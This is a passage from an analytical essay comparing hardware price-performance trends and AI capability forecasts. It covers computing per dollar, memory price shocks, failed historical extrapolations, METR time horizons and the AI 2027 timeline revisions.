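Koh and Magee's method follows whichever device performs best, so a fair comparison should switch from CPUs to GPUs and AI chips once those perform better. Even with that switch, none of these price-performance figures since 2005 matches the one-year doubling that Gray and Kurzweil reported around 2000. Coyle and Hampton's 3.7-year doubling time for GPUs before 2022 and Epoch AI's 1.7-year doubling time for AI chips since 2023 are measured too differently to show a new acceleration. Coyle and Hampton count each GPU model equally and use standard-precision arithmetic, while Epoch AI weights AI chips by sales and adjusts for precision.

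This evidence goes against the hyperbolic and double exponential curves as forecasts for computing per dollar. The piecewise curve came closer, but it also missed the slowdown after 2005, the kind of new trend Nagy and colleagues had warned about. Nobody appears to have refitted the three curves with the newer data. None of these measurements covers transmission or storage density.

### When prices move for other reasons

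The Thai floods made storage more expensive without making disks any worse, and in 2026 demand from AI data centers did the same to memory. According to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, third-quarter DRAM revenue rose 369 percent from a year earlier while shipments rose only about 4 percent, so each bit cost about 4.5 times as much. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending this year.

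If memory per dollar normally doubled every four years, a price rise of that size would cancel almost nine years of progress. Yet a record series would show only a gap in the data, not the fall. Physical measures such as bits per cubic centimeter avoid this problem, so they are worth tracking alongside prices.

### Does the acceleration survive without the mechanical era?

Much of the bend in the computing series comes from the contrast between slow mechanical calculators and fast electronic computers. An obvious check is to drop the mechanical machines and repeat the test on λ, but no published study appears to have done so. One of the six series starts after the nineteenth century and also bends upward, but starting later is not the same test as removing the mechanical machines.

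In Nordhaus's figures, computing costs fell faster after 1980 than between 1945 and 1980, so there was some acceleration within the electronic era, though a long slowdown interrupted it. Coyle and Hampton's figures add a second slowdown. In Nordhaus's logarithmic units, their rates of decline for CPU prices are 45 percent for 2000–2005, 21 percent for 2005–2015 and 3 percent for 2015–2022, compared with his 61 percent after 1995. The two series are not strictly comparable, since Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. But the electronic era on its own looks more like a series of speed-ups and slowdowns than a steady acceleration, so such a test could easily give different results for data ending in 2000 and data ending in 2022.

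### Two extrapolations that failed

Von Foerster's population curve fit the data well for decades before it failed. A hyperbola with 3 billion people in 1960 and a singularity in November 2026 gives 5 billion for 1987, which was about right. That year Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For February 2026 the same hyperbola gives about 270 billion, but the actual population was just over 8.3 billion, according to UN data reported by Selecciones (2026).

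The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since re-examined the claim with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population growth was exponential, then faster than exponential, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating that hyperbolic phase still gives a singularity in 2030. A curve can fit centuries of data and then pass an out-of-sample test lasting more than 25 years without indicating when it will stop working.

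The S-curve that Magee described erred in the other direction. Its ceiling was below 10,000 components per chip, but chips later held about a billion. On an S-curve, the growth rate is proportional to 1 − *y*/*C*, where *y* is the current level and *C* is the ceiling. At the 50 components of 1965, a ceiling of 10,000 lowers the growth rate by only half a percent of its value, and a ceiling of a billion barely lowers it. Moore had five data points, far too few to detect such a small difference.

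## What can the finding support in forecasts about AI?

Forecasts that use improvements in hardware to predict when advanced AI will arrive involve several steps. Each year a dollar buys more computing, and companies spend more dollars, so total computing grows faster than computing per dollar. Researchers also find algorithms that need fewer operations to get the same result. Together these gains produce more capable systems. The forecaster then picks a level of capability that matters and extends the trend to find the year when it reaches that level.

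The 2011 study is relevant only to the first step. Its data series covered calculators, computers, storage media and cables, and half of the series did not involve prices.

A hypothetical example shows how much the shape of the curve can matter to a forecast that depends on chips alone. Suppose that the first doubling of computing per dollar takes 2.5 years and that some goal requires a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings. At a constant rate, that takes 25 years. If each doubling takes 6.7 percent less time than the one before (λ = −0.1), it takes about 18.7 years, roughly six years less.

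### How much of AI progress comes from cheaper computing?

Few forecasts depend on chips alone, because the first three steps multiply:

effective computing = dollars spent × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective computing is the amount of computing that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. Because the factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, so one can calculate each factor's share of the total.

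Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The table combines these figures with the 49 percent annual gain in AI chips' performance per dollar.

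| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | 11% |
| Dollars spent | 4-fold | 39% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 50% |
| All three | 36-fold | 100% |

On these numbers, cheaper computing accounts for about a ninth of the growth. If its doubling time halved overnight, a gain that would have taken ten years would take nine. In the invented example, that halving takes almost 19 years.

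The inputs are rough because Anthropic's spending covers serving customers as well as training, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. An older estimate for 2012 to 2023 is threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, but that measures how quickly the most economical models match capabilities that others have already reached. Across this range, the share of cheaper computing stays between 7 and 14 percent.

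Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. That total includes later reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Since the figure applies only to most of the models, the largest may have used more. If outsiders overestimated the computing behind recent models in particular, they probably underestimated the progress in algorithms.

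Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the factors in the table affect one another. Some algorithms help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave a hypothetical case in which a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In such cases, cheaper chips also make better algorithms possible, so the table understates the contribution of cheaper chips.

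The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Better chips explain a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of nearly nine for smaller models, better software and changes in pricing. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

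### The 2023 projection of a thousandfold gain

Some people have relied far more on the first step. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, starts from Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar since 1900. The writer added a newly released $270 graphics card and fitted a double exponential to Kurzweil's curve by eye. On this curve, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and still shrinking. The writer projected that computing per dollar would improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold at a constant rate.

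The post does not cite the 2011 study and gives a different reason for trusting the long curve. Each kind of device improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, until another kind replaces it. A trend fitted to recent graphics chips therefore misses the next replacement. The writer added that anyone who projected a constant rate a decade ahead, at any time in the past century, would have guessed too low.

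Nordhaus's figures contradict that last claim, because costs fell more slowly in each of the three decades after 1955 than in the decade before it. Forecasters who assumed in 1955, 1965 or 1975 that costs would keep falling at the previous decade's rate would have overestimated the fall.

Commenters asked how the curve could yield a thousandfold gain in seven years and what would happen if the writer tested it on past data, but nobody posted such a test. The doubt about the arithmetic was justified, because a steady doubling time of 0.93 years gives only about a 180-fold gain in seven years. If the doubling time kept shrinking at the pace Kurzweil reported for the twentieth century, the gain would be about 250-fold. The writer replied that the number was approximate, but thought a gain of less than a hundredfold unlikely.

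Another commenter raised physical limits. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The writer answered that the curve was about price, which mass production and competition can lower even if chips stop getting faster. Prices had some room to fall, since NVIDIA reportedly kept 80 to 90 percent of the sale price of its leading chips as profit. But cutting that margin can lower prices only once, and the launch prices of NVIDIA's data-center chips have been rising.

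A former chip designer thought progress was already slowing. By the designer's count, performance per dollar improved 100-fold in the six years to 2003, another 100-fold in the nine years to 2012, and another 100-fold in the 11 years to 2023. Those intervals correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years.

The designer's view has held up better so far. At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar has grown about 3.3-fold in the three years since the post, while a doubling time of 0.93 years would have produced more than ninefold growth. At the measured pace, the gain would reach about 16-fold by 2030. Reaching 1,000-fold would now require a further 300-fold gain in four years, or a doubling every six months. Epoch AI's figure describes the average dollar spent on AI chips rather than the best value on the market, but that difference is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

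### Straight lines on graphs

People who appeal to "straight lines on graphs" usually make a more modest argument, that a quantity that has followed a straight line on a logarithmic chart for years will continue to do so, however strange the result looks. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, relied partly on this argument in March 2025 when he claimed a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for hype.

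In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared those forecasts and many others with what happened over the next 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. By Todd's account, it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

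This is good evidence against forecasters who ignored the trend, but weaker evidence for extrapolating straight lines. Todd explained that forecasters in early 2025 could choose between two lines, the long-run one and a steeper one that began in 2024. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between them. Progress then followed the steeper line, and Todd admitted giving too little weight to further acceleration.

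Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, also found within weeks that a forecast looked too low. In January 2026 the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the next model reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

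Todd's 18 months also happened to be a period of rapid progress. Straight-line forecasts made in 2005 would have been too optimistic about processor prices.

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that growth continues at a constant rate (λ = 0). Nagy and colleagues rejected that assumption for series spanning about a century, though it can still give good forecasts over a decade or two. Loose use of the word "exponential" obscures the assumption. Muehlhauser and Rieber describe a dispute in which the researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied that computing had grown exponentially, in the strict sense of a constant rate, and Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had denied that computers had improved enormously.

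### Do AI time horizons grow superexponentially?

The dispute over growth curves has moved from hardware to AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80 percent of the time.

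Horizons have doubled faster over time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, drew on a forecast that allowed for this kind of acceleration. In the forecast's superexponential version, each doubling of the horizon takes about 10 percent less time than the one before, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.15. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length.

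It is absurd for computing per dollar to reach infinity, but less absurd for time horizons, because an infinite horizon only means that an AI can handle tasks of any length as reliably as METR's threshold requires. This makes a superexponential curve more reasonable for time horizons, but it doesn't establish how fast the doubling times shrink.

Kokotajlo's estimates show how much a forecast depends on the shape of the trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo thought this would require an 80 percent horizon of one year and that horizons were doubling every four months. By Todd's account, the 80 percent horizon reached three hours in April 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, about 9.4 doublings remained. These would take until mid-2029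 at a constant rate, or until about May 2028 if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Kokotajlo had earlier set the requirement at three years, which would add six months to the constant-rate date but only about two to the other. The full model behind the forecast has more parts than this calculation.

In 2025, critics thought the data had already refuted the superexponential version. On LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5, an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right that the curve's date was too early, since models did not pass even three hours until the following April. But the rise from 25 minutes to three hours in eight months was sevenfold, while Greenblatt's 135-day doubling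 time would have produced only a 3.5-fold rise. Part of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have revised their views in both directions. In February 2026 they found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. In April Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted methods that depended less on time horizons because, as they explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which leads to vastly different predictions. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

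Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the 2011 study's comparison of curves. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a straight line, two joined lines, an exponential and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. The measures included the logarithm of METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Unlike Nagy and colleagues, Epoch AI fitted the curves to earlier AI models and compared how well they predicted later ones.

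Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines fit best overall, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. Several smoother curves fit individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a simpler fit with two segments, in which the growth rate rises by 90 percent in April 2024 for the Capabilities Index and by 40 percent in October 2024 for time horizons. As in the 2011 study, a constant growth rate fit less well than alternatives, none of which was clearly the best.

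Epoch AI's comparison of curves does not cite the 2011 paper, and Muehlhauser and Rieber cite the 2013 study of technology costs instead. The *AI 2027* forecast uses the same mathematics of shrinking doubling times but applies it to METR's time horizons for software tasks. Superexponential growth in the historical data on calculators and disk drives is not evidence of superexponential growth in time horizons.

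Growth in task length is harder to interpret than growth in storage density. A megabit is the same in any decade, but equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of models whose ability grows steadily will seem to speed up as it passes through the easy range and then slow down.

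Errors in the human task times affect the recent doubling time less than they affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still change if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler did not test.

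Ramez Naam, a critic of these extrapolations, doubts that the benchmark describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates, but a widening gap means that the benchmark trend does not apply to real work.

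METR has begun to test models on less well-defined tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

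How long the acceleration lasts depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which AI companies could expand quickly because they had spent so little on it before. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of their computing. Another possible cause is AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

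That would be the kind of feedback that produces hyperbolic growth. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless the companies or governments deliberately slow down.
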